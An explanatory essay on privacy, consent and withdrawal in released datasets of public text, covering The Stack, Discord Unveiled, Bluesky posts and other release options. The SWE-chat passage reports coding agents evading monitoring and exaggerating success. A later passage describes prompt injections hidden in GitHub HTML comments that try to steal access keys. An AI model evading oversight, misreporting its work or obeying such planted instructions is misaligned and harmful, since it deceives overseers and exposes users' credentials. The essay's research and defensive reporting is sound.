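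BigCode used StarPII to redact personal information from StarCoderData, the copy of The Stack it prepared for training its StarCoder model. This reduced what the model could learn about people, but BigCode did not run StarPII on The Stack itself, so anyone who downloaded that dataset could still read personal information that had been public on GitHub.

### How someone gets out

Developers can ask to have their code removed from The Stack through a web tool called "Am I in The Stack?". The tool lists the repositories in the dataset that belong to a given GitHub username and links to a removal request, which is filed as an issue in BigCode's GitHub repository and takes two clicks for someone already logged in. BigCode checks that the username matches the owner of the code, leaves the repositories out of the next version, and keeps a record so that they stay out of later ones. According to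 BigCode's *Datasets*, people can also ask BigCode to remove their commits and issues. BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months and promised to stop distributing it in its existing form if it could no longer be maintained.

If an issue like Noor Visser's were in the collection, she could ask for its removal under her username, tidepool88, as long as she had heard of The Stack. But her request would be a public GitHub issue with that username on it. Tomas Dekker has no account to match against the thread that names him, so he would have to email BigCode about the passage. BigCode leaves the decision about a repository to its owner, so the objector in *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack* could not act alone.

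When BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. This low number does not show that almost nobody minded, because people had less than three months to hear about the dataset and nobody had told them they were in it. BigCode announced the opt-out tool on 15 November 2022, which was also the cut-off for requests affecting version 1.1. The cut-off for version 1.2, which was used to train StarCoder, was 9 February 2023.

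BigCode's official pages list these cut-off dates but don't give a total of requests received or carried out. People who later looked through the public tracker counted more than 1,700 requests, nearly all still marked open. BigCode may have carried out some of these anyway, since it could be removing repositories in batches without closing each request. But people who made requests have no easy way to learn what happened, except by checking the tool again after every release.

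BigCode also held interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code for training, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. They liked knowing about the use and having a choice. However, BigCode recruited them at the Alan Turing Institute, an open-data event and the Mozilla Festival, which tend to attract supporters of open data. Among the people who did opt out, some objected to unpaid use, some feared legal liability if a model's output could be traced to them, some thought their code too poor to learn from, and some had left personal details in it.

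### Copies that escape, and the case for asking first

When a developer opts out, BigCode removes the developer's own repositories but not copies of their code in other people's. If a stranger has copied the developer's script into another project, as an open licence allows, that copy stays in the dataset, perhaps with the developer's email address in its first line. BigCode acknowledged this problem in the dataset's card and called for better mechanisms.

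The full version 3 of The Stack stores each distinct file once, with a list of every repository that contains it, and gives near-identical files a shared cluster number. Hugging Face could use these records to find every copy of an opted-out script. It is less clear whether it should delete them all, because the stranger who copied the script had permission to do so, may have improved it, and may want it in the dataset. The case for deleting copied passwords and home addresses is much clearer, since no licence gives anyone an interest in keeping them.

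Some of the people who opted out said that BigCode should have used an opt-in, which would include data only if its owner agreed. BigCode treated an open licence as partial consent and added the opt-out to supplement it.

An opt-in would greatly shrink the version 3 training set, which has about 4.9 trillion tokens. If the owners of 1% of repositories agreed, and their code was typical in length, about 49 billion tokens would remain, roughly a quarter of the version 1 training set. The owners who agreed would also tend to be people who follow AI research. This would be a serious loss for anyone who wants an open alternative to companies' private collections, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because the usefulness of a person's work has no bearing on whether that person agreed to share it. The complaint is even stronger for issues, since people like Noor never chose a licence.

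### The licence disputes

BigCode says it chose licences without an attribution clause because it could not guarantee that a model would credit the programmers whose work it reproduced. Yet under The Stack's terms, users must honour such clauses "when required", and MIT, one of the most common permissive licences, requires copies of the software to keep its copyright notice. The dataset records where each file came from, so a careful user can restore the credit. The objection is that some developers thought BigCode itself should credit them, but it left that duty to its users.

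Other complaints concern code published with no licence at all, in which the author keeps all rights by default. In *Legal issue(s)*, on the dataset's discussion page, valknight reported finding a project that had never carried an open licence and asked for distribution of all copies to stop until it was removed. In a separate complaint, also titled *Legal issue(s)*, arborelia objected to unlicensed code in version 2 and to the way removals worked. According to the tool, arborelia's code was gone from version 2.1, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which contained it. Arborelia also said that BigCode had trained its next model, StarCoder2, on 2.0.1 while requiring everyone else to move to newer versions.

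A project can reasonably keep an old version of a dataset online, because other researchers can't check a model against data that no longer exist. But while the old version is available, people can still get the removed data from it. BigCode could have kept version 2.0.1 for auditors and offered the public only 2.1, much as it had kept the original 102 TB for its stewards.

### Version 3

Hugging Face released version 3 in July 2026. The earlier versions differed in what a user actually received, as the table shows.

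| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest data | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Full release | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training set | About 200 billion tokens | About 550 billion tokens | About 4.9 trillion tokens |
| What users download | The files' text | File IDs only | The files' text |
| GitHub discussions | 54 GB of issues, in a companion dataset | Used alongside the code to train StarCoder2 | None |

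Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* documents a corpus drawn from 224 million repositories, which anyone can download in full. StarPII, a tool that replaces the names, addresses and keys it finds with placeholders, was run on the training set (15.9 TB of code from 173 million repositories) but not on the full corpus. The documentation warns that files in the full corpus may contain emails, credentials and other personal data, and it makes users responsible for redacting whatever they derive from the corpus.

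Because both collections are public, the redaction hides little from a curious reader. Each file in the training set comes with its repository, path and exact commit, so a reader can find what a placeholder replaced by looking up the same file in the full corpus, or often on GitHub. Redaction still serves its other purpose from version 1, which is to keep a model from learning the details, and a company that trains on the redacted set avoids a good deal of risk with no extra work.

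Hugging Face's position is defensible up to a point, because the files were already on GitHub, redaction tools damage code, and researchers studying leaked credentials need the originals. However, the August snapshot still contains an access key that a developer deleted in September 2025. Cancelling the key makes the copy harmless, but there is no equivalent fix for a phone number or a remark about a colleague. The full corpus also lists 28.3 billion files whose contents it omits, such as images and very large files, with enough detail to find them on GitHub. Those details include filenames, which can themselves identify people, as in `noor-visser-cv.pdf`.

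The documentation also includes a reminder, similar to GitHub's rule, to use only public, non-personal information in open-access research. Researchers can hardly follow that advice until they have downloaded the unredacted corpus, and how well they redact it then depends on their tools and patience. BigCode spent $39,000 on annotations for its own detector, and a student will probably use a cheaper one.

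Version 3 leaves out issues and pull requests, so an issue like Noor's is absent for now. Hugging Face says this is a matter of scope, as the release concentrates on source code and notebooks and omits the other material that went into StarCoder2, such as documentation and Wikipedia.

Files under a licence that Hugging Face classes as non-permissive are also absent. Files with no detected licence are included and labelled "no_license" in the training set. Users must follow the original licence of every file, but an unlicensed file has no terms to follow, so the dispute that valknight and arborelia raised is still open, on a larger scale. People can still opt out, and Hugging Face removes their repositories before each patch release.

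### Two billion Discord messages

In late 2024, 15 researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil set out to build a general collection of Discord conversations. Discord communities, called servers, have separate channels for different subjects. Large public servers can appear in a directory called Discovery, where users can read their public messages without joining. The researchers queried the directory with every combination of up to four letters and digits, about 1.7 million queries if capitals don't count (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025, *Discord Unveiled*). They found 31,673 servers, picked 10% at random, and downloaded every message still visible in their public channels, back to Discord's launch in 2015.

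The resulting dataset contained 2.05 billion messages from 4.74 million users on 3,167 servers. Bots wrote about 18% of the messages. The rest average about 356 per user, though a minority of users presumably wrote most of them. The number of messages per user matters more for re-identification than the total, because Lermen and colleagues found that people are much easier to identify when a dataset links many of their posts.

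To protect users' privacy, the team replaced usernames with invented names, one per person, and replaced user and message IDs with hashes cut to 12 characters. It also deleted the display name field and hashed any user IDs it found in the messages. It left the rest of the text unchanged, so a message thanking "Noor from the clinic" would still include her name. Each message also kept its time and channel, and each file included its server's ID, so a reader could find the original message on Discord and see its author's username.

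The hashes were also weak. Members can copy each other's Discord IDs from the app, and the paper names the hash function and mentions no secret key, so a member could probably hash someone's ID and find the match in the dataset.

Aquino and colleagues defended the release by pointing out that all the messages came from servers that Discord's terms treat as public, and that every user accepts those terms on signing up. They had also followed the rules of Discord's API, documented their methods, and kept to the practice of earlier studies. They conceded that no method guarantees anonymity. They also argued that the release would help research, because Twitter and Facebook had restricted researchers' access to data, and Discord, where volunteers do most of the moderation, had been studied far less than either. They hoped that others would use the messages to study moderation, political debate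 and mental health, or to build chatbots.

Discord contradicted the claim about its rules. A spokesperson told the press that user accounts had scraped the servers without permission, in breach of the company's terms. Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*, which printed the statement, also reported that Discord was investigating and planned to take enforcement action. Discord acknowledged that the servers were "discoverable and widely accessible" and that the researchers seemed to have tried to protect people's identities.

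It is less clear whether the messages were public in a sense that matters to the people who wrote them. 404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online* (2025) argued that Discord's chatrooms feel much less public than Twitter or Reddit because nobody can search across them, and that many users are children who could not have expected jokes on a gaming server to end up in a research file. Moderators and users in some communities panicked at the news. Aquino and colleagues described Discord conversation as "semi-private" when explaining why it was worth studying. That description is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with their ethics section, which relies on the conversations being public.

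The objection was stronger because the paper describes no way for people to find out whether they were included or to ask for removal. One of its proposed uses is also to identify "at-risk behavior", including self-harm, among people who talk about their mental health. Such research could do real good, but a file open to everyone is a poor way to support it, because a harasser could find vulnerable people with the same search a psychologist would use.

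At least one researcher was also uneasy. In a short comment with the same title as 404 Media's article, Greenhalgh (2025) admitted that the project would once have seemed interesting, but that a career built on similar methods now felt uncomfortably close to surveillance.

Around the time the Brazilian dataset was released, a programmer released Searchcord, a search tool built on a separate collection of Discord messages with the usernames left in. A year earlier, a service named Spy.pet had used bots to archive whole servers, including some that were not public, until Discord banned the accounts behind it. Wherever such a collection overlaps with the Brazilian dataset, a program could match messages by their text and time and replace the pseudonyms with the real usernames.

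### How the Discord release ended

The team had submitted its paper to ICWSM, an academic conference on social media. Soon after the press coverage, a forum user quoted a notice on Zenodo, the public archive that hosted the files. According to the notice, downloads were "temporarily suspended" at the request of the conference's programme chairs. Others found that the links no longer worked. In July 2025 the paper's listing still showed a single version, submitted to the conference, with no sign of withdrawal. The public record doesn't show whether the suspension became permanent or whether Discord took the enforcement action it had promised.

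By then at least one complete copy was available elsewhere. The full archive is 118 GB compressed. 404 Media reported that a 6.2 GB sample expanded to 108 GB, so the full archive would expand to about 2 TB if it compresses equally well, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The suspension did have some effect, since one person who had hoped to experiment with the messages over a weekend had to ask strangers for a copy.

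Discord has since made some conversations of the same kind easier to find. In *Making Content from Discoverable Servers Easier to Discover* (2026), Discord calls listed servers "the most public spaces on Discord", which supports part of the Brazilian team's defence. Each listed server has had a page on the open web since 16 November 2026, and some messages from public channels are due to appear on those pages and in search engines from mid-December.

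Discord's plan includes protections that the dataset lacked and the researchers could have provided. Discord announced the plan three weeks before the first pages went live, and server administrators could exclude channels from the day of the announcement. According to TechSpot's *Discord will make some channels and messages searchable on Google*, the search results will cover only answers posted after mid-December and won't show usernames or avatars. Older messages are therefore excluded, and people who post later can know in advance that their answers may be searchable. But public channels are included unless an administrator changes the setting, so Discord, like BigCode, treats a failure to opt out as consent.

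### A million Bluesky posts

Bluesky provides a real-time stream of its public posts that any program can read without special permission. In November 2024 a machine-learning librarian at Hugging Face collected a million posts from this stream and published them, with each author's account identifier, for language-model experiments and social media research. Many Bluesky users had recently left X, partly because it planned to train AI on their posts, and Bluesky had just assured them that it would not do the same. They were furious about the release. The librarian removed the data within hours and apologised, accepting that the release had violated principles of transparency and consent.

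The withdrawal was quick and complete, and it came with an explanation, but it made very little difference to the availability of Bluesky posts. Within days other people had published larger datasets, some apparently to provoke the users who had complained. One contained almost 300 million posts with no anonymisation. The creators of these datasets had no professional reputation at stake and no reason to respond to criticism.

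Earlier that year, academics had released a collection of 235 million Bluesky posts by about 4 million people, and it had drawn much less attention, so the size of the set can't explain the anger. People seem to have been bothered more by an AI company employee offering a million posts for machine learning than by academics offering far more for social science.

Bluesky compared itself to the open web, where a site can ask crawlers to stay away but can't make them. It said it wanted to let users state whether they agreed to outside use, and that outside developers would have to respect the answer. Such a signal would help people who want to respect users' wishes, such as the librarian who apologised, but it wouldn't stop the people who published the 300 million posts.

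When someone deletes a post, Bluesky's stream broadcasts the deletion, so a program that stays connected can delete its own copy. A published file lacks this protection because downloaded copies don't receive deletion notices.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

The best evidence on withdrawn datasets comes from face and person recognition. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three well-known image datasets. The creators of two of these, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's set of about ten million photographs of 100,000 people, taken from the web, and DukeMTMC was video of people walking across an American university's campus. Researchers kept using both afterwards.

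They could do so because other people had kept copies and shared them. Some had made derivatives, such as a cleaned-up version of the Microsoft photographs or a set of cropped figures from the campus video, and these stayed online under their own names. A researcher who downloaded a derivative might never have visited the original dataset's page before it disappeared. Models trained on the images also remained in circulation, so people could benefit from the data without having a copy. Peng and colleagues add that unclear announcements made things worse. Someone who finds a dead link can't tell whether the creators had ethical doubts or a server broke.

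All of this applies to text, which is smaller and easier to copy than photographs. The table compares what was successfully removed from each of the three releases.

| | The Stack | Discord Unveiled | Bluesky posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set off the removal | Individual owners of code, commits or issues | The conference's chairs | The person who had published them |
| What people could no longer download | The listed material, in later versions | The entire dataset, from its original host | The entire dataset, from its original host |
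| What remained | Older versions, copies in other repositories, trained models | Copies made earlier, and the messages on Discord | Copies made earlier, larger sets by others, and the posts on Bluesky |

Data from a released dataset is hardest to remove from models already trained on it. BigCode notes in its card that removing particular information from a trained model is an unsolved technical problem, and gave this as a reason to redact before training. Someone who opted out of The Stack in March 2023 was too late to be left out of StarCoder's training data, even if later versions of the dataset exclude their code.

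Withdrawing a dataset still helps because it stops newcomers, probably the largest group of potential users, from casually downloading it. It also lets reviewers ask why a team used a dataset that its creators had disowned. But while careful researchers stop using the data, careless or hostile ones, who were the greater worry to begin with, keep their copies.

Peng and colleagues recommend that responsibility for a dataset continue after release and be shared beyond its creators. Conferences and hosting sites can influence people whom a creator can't reach. The Discord case supports this recommendation, since the conference chairs could ask for a suspension that no individual user could have obtained. It would have helped more if someone had asked about consent before the files went online, and if the notice had told people who already had the files what to do with them.

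The terms for the first version of The Stack were meant to address that problem. Everyone who downloaded the dataset had to agree to switch to newer versions and to hold anyone they shared it with to the same terms. BigCode had no practical way to check this, and if arborelia is right, it didn't follow the rule itself. The documentation for version 3 doesn't repeat the rule. Hugging Face released that version under the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which lets people keep and redistribute a database as long as they credit its source. If a developer opts out today, the next patch release will leave out their data, but anyone who already has the current release may keep sharing it.

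## What can a team release in place of the raw collection?

A team can't recall a dataset once others have downloaded it, so it has to decide before release how much of people's writing to include. The options range from releasing nearly all the text to publishing only a paper. Several protect people less than they seem to, because the original posts are usually still online.

### Redacted text from people who opted in

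A team can publish almost everything if it starts with people who chose to make their text public and then removes personal details. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) did this with logs of coding agents, which are AI programs that read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Some developers install a tool from the company Entire that records their agent sessions and stores the logs in the project's GitHub repository, which gives them a searchable record of how their code came about. The researchers' program searches GitHub for public repositories with these logs and keeps adding new sessions to the dataset. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 repositories. By September, the dataset covered 707, with almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts.

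The team included only repositories whose licences allow redistribution, and did not collect images that developers had attached to their prompts. It ran Presidio over every prompt and response to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and used TruffleHog to remove passwords and access keys. Stanford University's ethics board reviewed the procedure and judged it exempt.

Other researchers can do nearly everything with this release that its creators could. They have used it for work that would have been impossible with summary figures. Two groups have used the sessions to build tests in which a simulated user gives a coding agent instructions over several turns. Another group uses them as examples of harmless behaviour when calibrating programs that monitor agents. The research organisation Transluce searched them for misconduct and found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions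 and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%.

The developers installed a tool built to record these conversations and agreed to log their sessions in public. This is much better evidence of consent than Noor Visser's bug report, though it isn't quite the same as agreeing to join a research dataset. Their agreement doesn't cover a colleague whom a developer complains about in a prompt.

Baumann and colleagues describe removing personal details from prompts and responses, but don't mention doing the same for the results of the agents' actions, which are also in the dataset. The agents made nearly 300,000 calls to read files and more than 30,000 to run network programs. If Noor asked an agent to find her backup fault, it would probably open `restore.log`, and the path containing her name could remain in the result even if Presidio had cleaned her prompt perfectly. A team that follows this example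 should redact every field. Even then, a determined reader can look up the unredacted logs, because they are still on GitHub and the dataset links sessions to commits.

Relying on volunteers also affects what the data can show. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and sessions whose output the developer abandoned may never reach the public log. Between the April and September releases, the share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The agents may have improved, or different developers may have joined. Because the text is available, another team can investigate the cause, for instance by comparing only repositories in both releases.

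### Text without usernames

A team that has no consent can publish a small selection of posts without their authors' names. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 145 million GitHub issues, pull requests, comments and README files (projects' introductory pages) for instructions to AI agents that people had hidden. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source, but an agent that reads the source receives them. Outside the README files, they found 2,281 hidden instructions, of which 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent. Many of those attacks tried to steal access keys. Most of the other instructions were harmless, such as notes that a project's own agents leave for each other.

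Nakibly and Babo published every finding, the evidence for its label, and the program that detected it. They left out GitHub usernames and replaced credentials with a placeholder. They kept the attack texts unchanged, with a warning never to give them to an agent that can act. They reasoned that developers need real attacks to test their defences, and noted that the texts were already public and that earlier public research had covered the agents in most of the targeted projects.

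The argument is convincing, because an attack can depend on its exact wording, and a paraphrase would then be useless for testing. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline, one small model followed 8 of them and four other models followed none. Another team can now repeat that test on a newer model. The release gives imitators a ready-made collection, but these attacks rarely worked, and none worked once the team stripped out the HTML comments.

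Leaving out usernames offers only modest protection here. The paper gives repository names and issue numbers for its examples, so a reader can open an issue and see who filed it. A label can also wrongly identify someone as trying to steal access keys. Nakibly and Babo acknowledge that it is hard to tell an attack from a security researcher's test. They also discovered that 60% of the findings their AI classifier confirmed were text that GitHub had copied from a project's own template. Without checking for this, they would have attributed instructions to contributors who had not written them.

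When the team checked the findings again on 10 November 2026, 8 of the 43 attacks were gone from GitHub and one had changed. The published data still contain all of them, and the team used its stored text to include them in the replay. This helps security research, but the data also preserve 32 deleted instructions about matters such as the language an AI reviewer should use. The people who wrote those instructions may have had ordinary reasons for deleting them.

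Keeping the release small protects people better than leaving out usernames. The 2,281 findings are about one in 63,000 of the issues, pull requests and comments the team searched. A team that needs only a few thousand posts to support its claims can leave the millions of others out of its release.

### Annotations and links without the text

A team can release the posts' IDs instead of their text, so that other researchers can retrieve the posts from the original site. For example, a record might contain the backup program's repository name, the number of Noor's issue and the label "permission error". To rehydrate the dataset, another researcher runs a script that downloads the issue from GitHub and attaches the label to it. The issue may have been edited since the team labeled it, and if the project's administrators have deleted it, the script returns an error. The method became common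 in research on Twitter, whose rules restricted sharing the full text of tweets but allowed researchers to share IDs.

Rehydrating a million GitHub issues one by one takes 200 hours, or more than eight days, at the standard limit of 5,000 requests an hour. It also shifts some responsibility to everyone who does it, because they are making their own collection and have to accept the platform's terms and comply with data protection law.

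*Scientific Code Search at Scale* (Pantha, Kumbam and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 dataset of 5,264 scientific software repositories, gathered to test how well search engines find the right tool for a research question. For copyright reasons, the public version leaves out the README files, anything derived from their text, such as cleaned-up versions and lists of topics, and material from web pages that the READMEs link to. The team released its metadata, its annotations and the record of where each repository came from under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit. Users can run scripts to fetch the missing text from the original repositories, where the original licences apply.

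Restoring this dataset requires downloading the READMEs and cleaning them up again with a language model, which may write them differently this time. Those differences could affect results. Pantha and colleagues measured search quality on a scale where a system scores 1 if a correct repository always ranks first and 0.5 if the top correct one always ranks second. One search model scored 0.45 on the plain READMEs and 0.53 on a combination of the cleaned versions and other material. A team can publish a hash of each text so that others can check whether they have restored the same version. This is safe for long documents, but anyone could guess the wording of a very short comment and check the guess against its hash.

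The protection also applies only to that corpus. For a separate test of code search, the same team published 117,950 pieces of code from these repositories in full, because the test requires a collection of code to search.

For forum posts, the remaining danger comes mostly from the annotations, because each one can be traced to a person. Explanations can be more harmful than labels. Pantha and colleagues record the language model's reasons for each classification so that users can audit them. This is harmless for astronomy software, but if a model explained why it had marked Noor's issue as urgent, it would probably mention her surgery.

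Rehydration also respects deletions only if people fetch the text from the live website. Someone with the ID of a deleted issue may find its text in GH Archive instead. This is becoming harder for recent threads, since Nakibly and Babo found that in August 2026 the archive held about 2% of the issue volume their own crawl recorded.

### Gated downloads and secure environments

A team can also keep the text intact and restrict who receives it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face let a dataset's owner accept everyone who fills in a form or decide on each request individually. Automatic approval gives the team little more than the name each person chose to enter, while individual approval lets it ask for an employer, a research plan and proof of ethics review before granting access. BigCode uses individual approval for its annotations of private details.

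The terms usually forbid recipients from identifying anyone or sharing the file. They can also limit its use to the approved project and require recipients to delete posts when the team asks and destroy their copy by a set date. Stack Exchange's licence does not allow such terms.

Terms of use are hard to enforce because the team can't see what recipients do with the data. It can refuse later versions to a person who breaks the rules, complain to their employer or sue for breach of contract, but only if it finds out. Planting a few invented records, different in each copy, helps trace a leak but doesn't undo it. An agreement signed by a university gives the team more leverage than one person clicking to accept terms on a web page, since the university can discipline its staff and may want data from the same source again.

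A team can keep the data in a secure environment, or enclave, instead of handing out copies. Researchers log in to a remote computer, analyse the data there and take away only results that staff have checked. The Social Media Archive (SOMAR) at the University of Michigan runs an enclave that includes data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Applicants describe their project, show that an ethics board has approved or exempted it, and have their institution sign a data use agreement. If they break the agreement, the archive can end their access and report them to their institution.

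This suits forum text well because researchers without internet access can't search for the original post, although they can still remember the text or photograph the screen. They can also run the original team's program on exactly the same text, which rehydration can't guarantee. When someone asks for a thread to be removed, the host can delete it from the copy everyone uses.

Reviewers can check tables and charts most easily before they leave the enclave. A language model trained inside it is much harder to check, because it may have memorised passages that no reviewer thinks to test for. Enclaves also cost money to run and tend to exclude people without a university affiliation, including many of the developers whose discussions they might hold. For a small team with one dataset, using an established archive is more realistic than building an enclave.

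### Paraphrases and aggregate figures

A team can withhold the raw posts and publish reworded examples instead. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied hostility over AI in 931,640 Reddit posts. They reasoned that people still expect some privacy when they post in public, so they reworded every Reddit example in the paper and left out usernames, web addresses and community names. They used author identifiers only for overall statistics, and their institution's ethics board approved the study.

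Zhang and colleagues' main result is that 30.0% of posts were toxic in communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. Readers can't check the label on any particular post, but the names of the 25 communities, the dates and the category definitions are all in the paper. The posts came from two Reddit archives that other researchers also use, so another team could collect much the same material and see whether it gets similar figures.

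Paraphrasing works poorly when the wording is the evidence. A reworded insult may sound milder or harsher than the original, so readers can't easily judge whether "toxic" was a fair label. Paraphrasing can also leave identifying facts in place. "An administrator at a Frisian dental practice had an operation coming up" shares no phrase with Noor's post but describes her just as well. A careful team drops facts that its argument doesn't need, then has an AI agent with web search try to find the original post before the paper appears.

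Aggregate figures can reveal information about individuals when the groups are small. Zhang and colleagues' smallest community had 54 posts after cleaning, so a single post makes up almost 2% of it. Comparing two versions of a table can do the same. Suppose a team reports 3 hostile replies out of 40, then removes rowanb's reply at their request and reports 2 out of 39. Anyone who knows about the request can tell that the team had labelled that reply hostile. Rounding the figures and leaving out very small counts makes such inferences harder.

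Figures can also expose a whole community. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, a study of AI in education, warns that its results show which Reddit communities have the most bitter disputes, and that someone could use that information to choose targets for harassment or fake grassroots campaigns.

That team reports aggregate results and paraphrases sensitive posts in its paper, but the dataset it plans to deposit removes much of this protection. Each record has the full text, time, community and post ID, and anyone with the ID can find the original of a paraphrased post. The team hashes the usernames but mentions no secret key, so they are as weakly protected as the user IDs in Discord Unveiled.

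The labels in that dataset add a further risk. One topic, personal accounts of academic misconduct, includes confessions and denials and makes up 7.8% of the posts analysed, or nearly 20,000. Each record includes its topic, so a university official could filter for these posts and open the originals. The dataset also includes a language model's guess at whether each author is a student or a member of staff. In a check of 200 users, the model agreed with one human annotator 57% of the time and with the other 63%, so many people may be mislabelled. The ethics statement lists reporting only aggregates as a safeguard, but this doesn't protect people whose individual records are in the released dataset.

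### Nothing but the paper

Lermen and colleagues, who used language models to match pseudonymous accounts to real people, released neither their processed datasets nor their code. They wanted to avoid exposing the people in their tests and giving others a working tool for identifying strangers. The Hacker News users had already linked to their own LinkedIn pages, but releasing the processed data could still have exposed them further, because that data gathered each person's scattered details into one profile. Few of those users are likely to have done that themselves.

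Withholding the code probably achieves less, because the paper explains the stages of the attack and a competent programmer could build something similar with commercial models. Withholding it does keep the attack from people who would only have run a finished program. A jealous former partner or a harasser is more likely to be in that group than a professional investigator is.

Other researchers can't check whether the agent named the right people, but they can test the general claim on different data. The experiments by Li and by Wen and Li on Anthropic's published interviews support that claim. A team that withholds the raw data can let a reviewer or an outside auditor inspect it privately. The team still has to protect its own copy from theft, or destroy it once nobody needs it to answer questions about the paper.

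The table compares the options. The last column assumes that someone deletes a post from the original website after the team's release.

| Release | What others can check | Who can get access | Does a deleted post disappear from the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted text from people who opted in | Almost everything, including the labels, except where redaction removed evidence | Anyone | Only from later versions, if the team removes it; downloaded copies keep it |
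| Selected text without usernames | The labels on the published posts, but not what the team overlooked elsewhere | Anyone | Only from later versions, if the team removes it; downloaded copies keep it |
| Annotations and IDs, with scripts | The labels on posts that are still online | Anyone for the list; for the text, anyone the platform allows to fetch it | The text is missing from new downloads; the ID, the label and earlier downloads remain |
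| Gated download | Almost everything, within the terms | People who accept the terms or whom the team approves | Only if the team tells recipients and they delete it |
| Secure environment | Almost everything, including the original analysis on the same text | Approved researchers, usually through an institution | Yes, once the host deletes it from the shared copy |
| Paraphrases and aggregate figures | Whether the figures are consistent, and whether a new collection gives similar ones | Anyone who can read the paper | There is no public dataset; the paraphrase and the count remain in the paper |
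| The paper alone | The reasoning, and whether the method works on other data | Anyone who can read the paper | There is no public dataset; the team's private copy keeps the post unless the team deletes it |

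## What does withholding the data cost?

Suppose a team trains a model on ten million GitHub threads, reports that it diagnoses software faults well, and publishes only the paper. Other researchers can't rerun the analysis, so a mistake in the team's program may go unnoticed. They can't search the threads for malicious code or for people like Noor Visser. They also can't tell whether the faults in the team's test appeared in the training threads with their solutions. To improve on the model, they have to collect the threads again.

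### Four separate losses

In 2019 the US National Academies distinguished reproducing a result, which means getting consistent figures from the same data and code, from replicating it, which means collecting new data and reaching the same conclusion. Withholding the data prevents other researchers from reproducing a result but not from trying to replicate it. But if a second team finds half as much hostility on GitHub as the first, nobody can tell without the original data whether one team made an error or the two collected different threads.

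An audit examines the text itself, regardless of what the team concluded from it. Outsiders might look for personal details, abuse or code copied without permission.

Leaked tests are a particular problem for models trained on developer discussions. SWE-bench Verified consists of real GitHub issues, so a corpus of GitHub threads may contain both its questions and, in the linked pull requests, the answers. A model that has seen them can score well from memory. To check for this, someone has to search the training text for passages from the test. Searching for exact matches isn't enough, because a leaked solution could have a renamed variable or a different comment. Near-duplicates are common in code. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced BigCode's dataset, reports that 38.6% of the permissively licensed files were near-duplicates of other files.

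Collecting the data again is expensive. Kocetkov and colleagues ran a cluster of computers for a couple of months to download the repositories for The Stack. A small university group might not be able to afford that, and even if it could, it would get a different collection.

Partial releases make up for these losses to different degrees.

| Release | Rerun the analysis | Audit the text | Check for leaked tests | Build on the work |
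|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted text | Mostly | Yes, for details that redaction missed | Mostly | Yes |
| IDs and labels | Only on posts still online | Only on posts still online | By ID, or by text for posts still online | After a new download |
| Gated download | Approved people can | Approved people can | Approved people can | Within the terms |
| Secure environment | Approved researchers can | Approved researchers can | Yes, if they may bring the test in | Mostly inside the environment |
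| Aggregate figures and code | No, but a replication is easier | No | No | The code saves some work |
| Trained model | No | Only for text the model repeats | Only through indirect signs | Yes, by training it further |

An ID list can help find leaked tests even when the text of the threads is withheld. If a test names the issue behind each question, anyone can check those issues against the list without reading the threads. This comparison misses copies, such as a blog post that quotes the issue in full.

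### BigCode's case for openness

Kocetkov and colleagues report that before BigCode released The Stack, OpenAI had trained Codex on 179 GB of Python files from 54 million repositories without releasing the files or saying how they were licensed. CodeGen's developers had released the model's weights but not their private Python dataset. Each new group therefore had to work out for itself how to filter and clean similar data. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on several versions of their own data and found that removing near-duplicates significantly improved performance. Other groups could use the cleaned version immediately.

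They also argued that outsiders would find and report problems the makers had missed, such as personal details or malicious code. An early correction may be an example, though the paper doesn't say whether the person who prompted it was an outsider. After the experiments were finished, this person pointed out that the team had classed three licences as permissive although they require people to share certain changes to the code. The team removed the affected files, which were less than 0.5% of the Python data. The complaints by valknight and arborelia about unlicensed code are clearer examples, because both came from members of the public who had looked through the released dataset.

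BigCode's argument is strongest for errors that a dataset's makers have no reason to look for. Developers can recognise their own code far more easily than a team handling hundreds of millions of files can. But reporting an error helps only if somebody acts on the report, and most removal requests on BigCode's tracker have received no visible answer.

### The CommonPool audit

The most thorough recent test of the argument concerns DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pictures with captions, gathered from the web and released in April 2023 to train image models. Its creators published the captions, links to the pictures, and a program that downloads the pictures and blurs any faces it detects. They warned that the collection very probably contained sensitive data.

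In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited a random sample of 12.8 million entries (0.1% of the total) that they downloaded in April 2025. They used a program to extract text from the images, then ran Presidio and keyword searches over that text and the captions. Because Presidio raised many false alarms, they counted an item only after a person had looked at it.

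To find job applications, for example, the team searched for keywords such as "resume" and "cover letter". This produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Discarding illegible and obviously fake documents left 805. The team then looked for each applicant online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news article shared the name and at least three other details, such as a job title, city or graduation year. This confirmed that 168 of the documents were about real people. Extrapolating to the whole collection gives between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents at 95% confidence.

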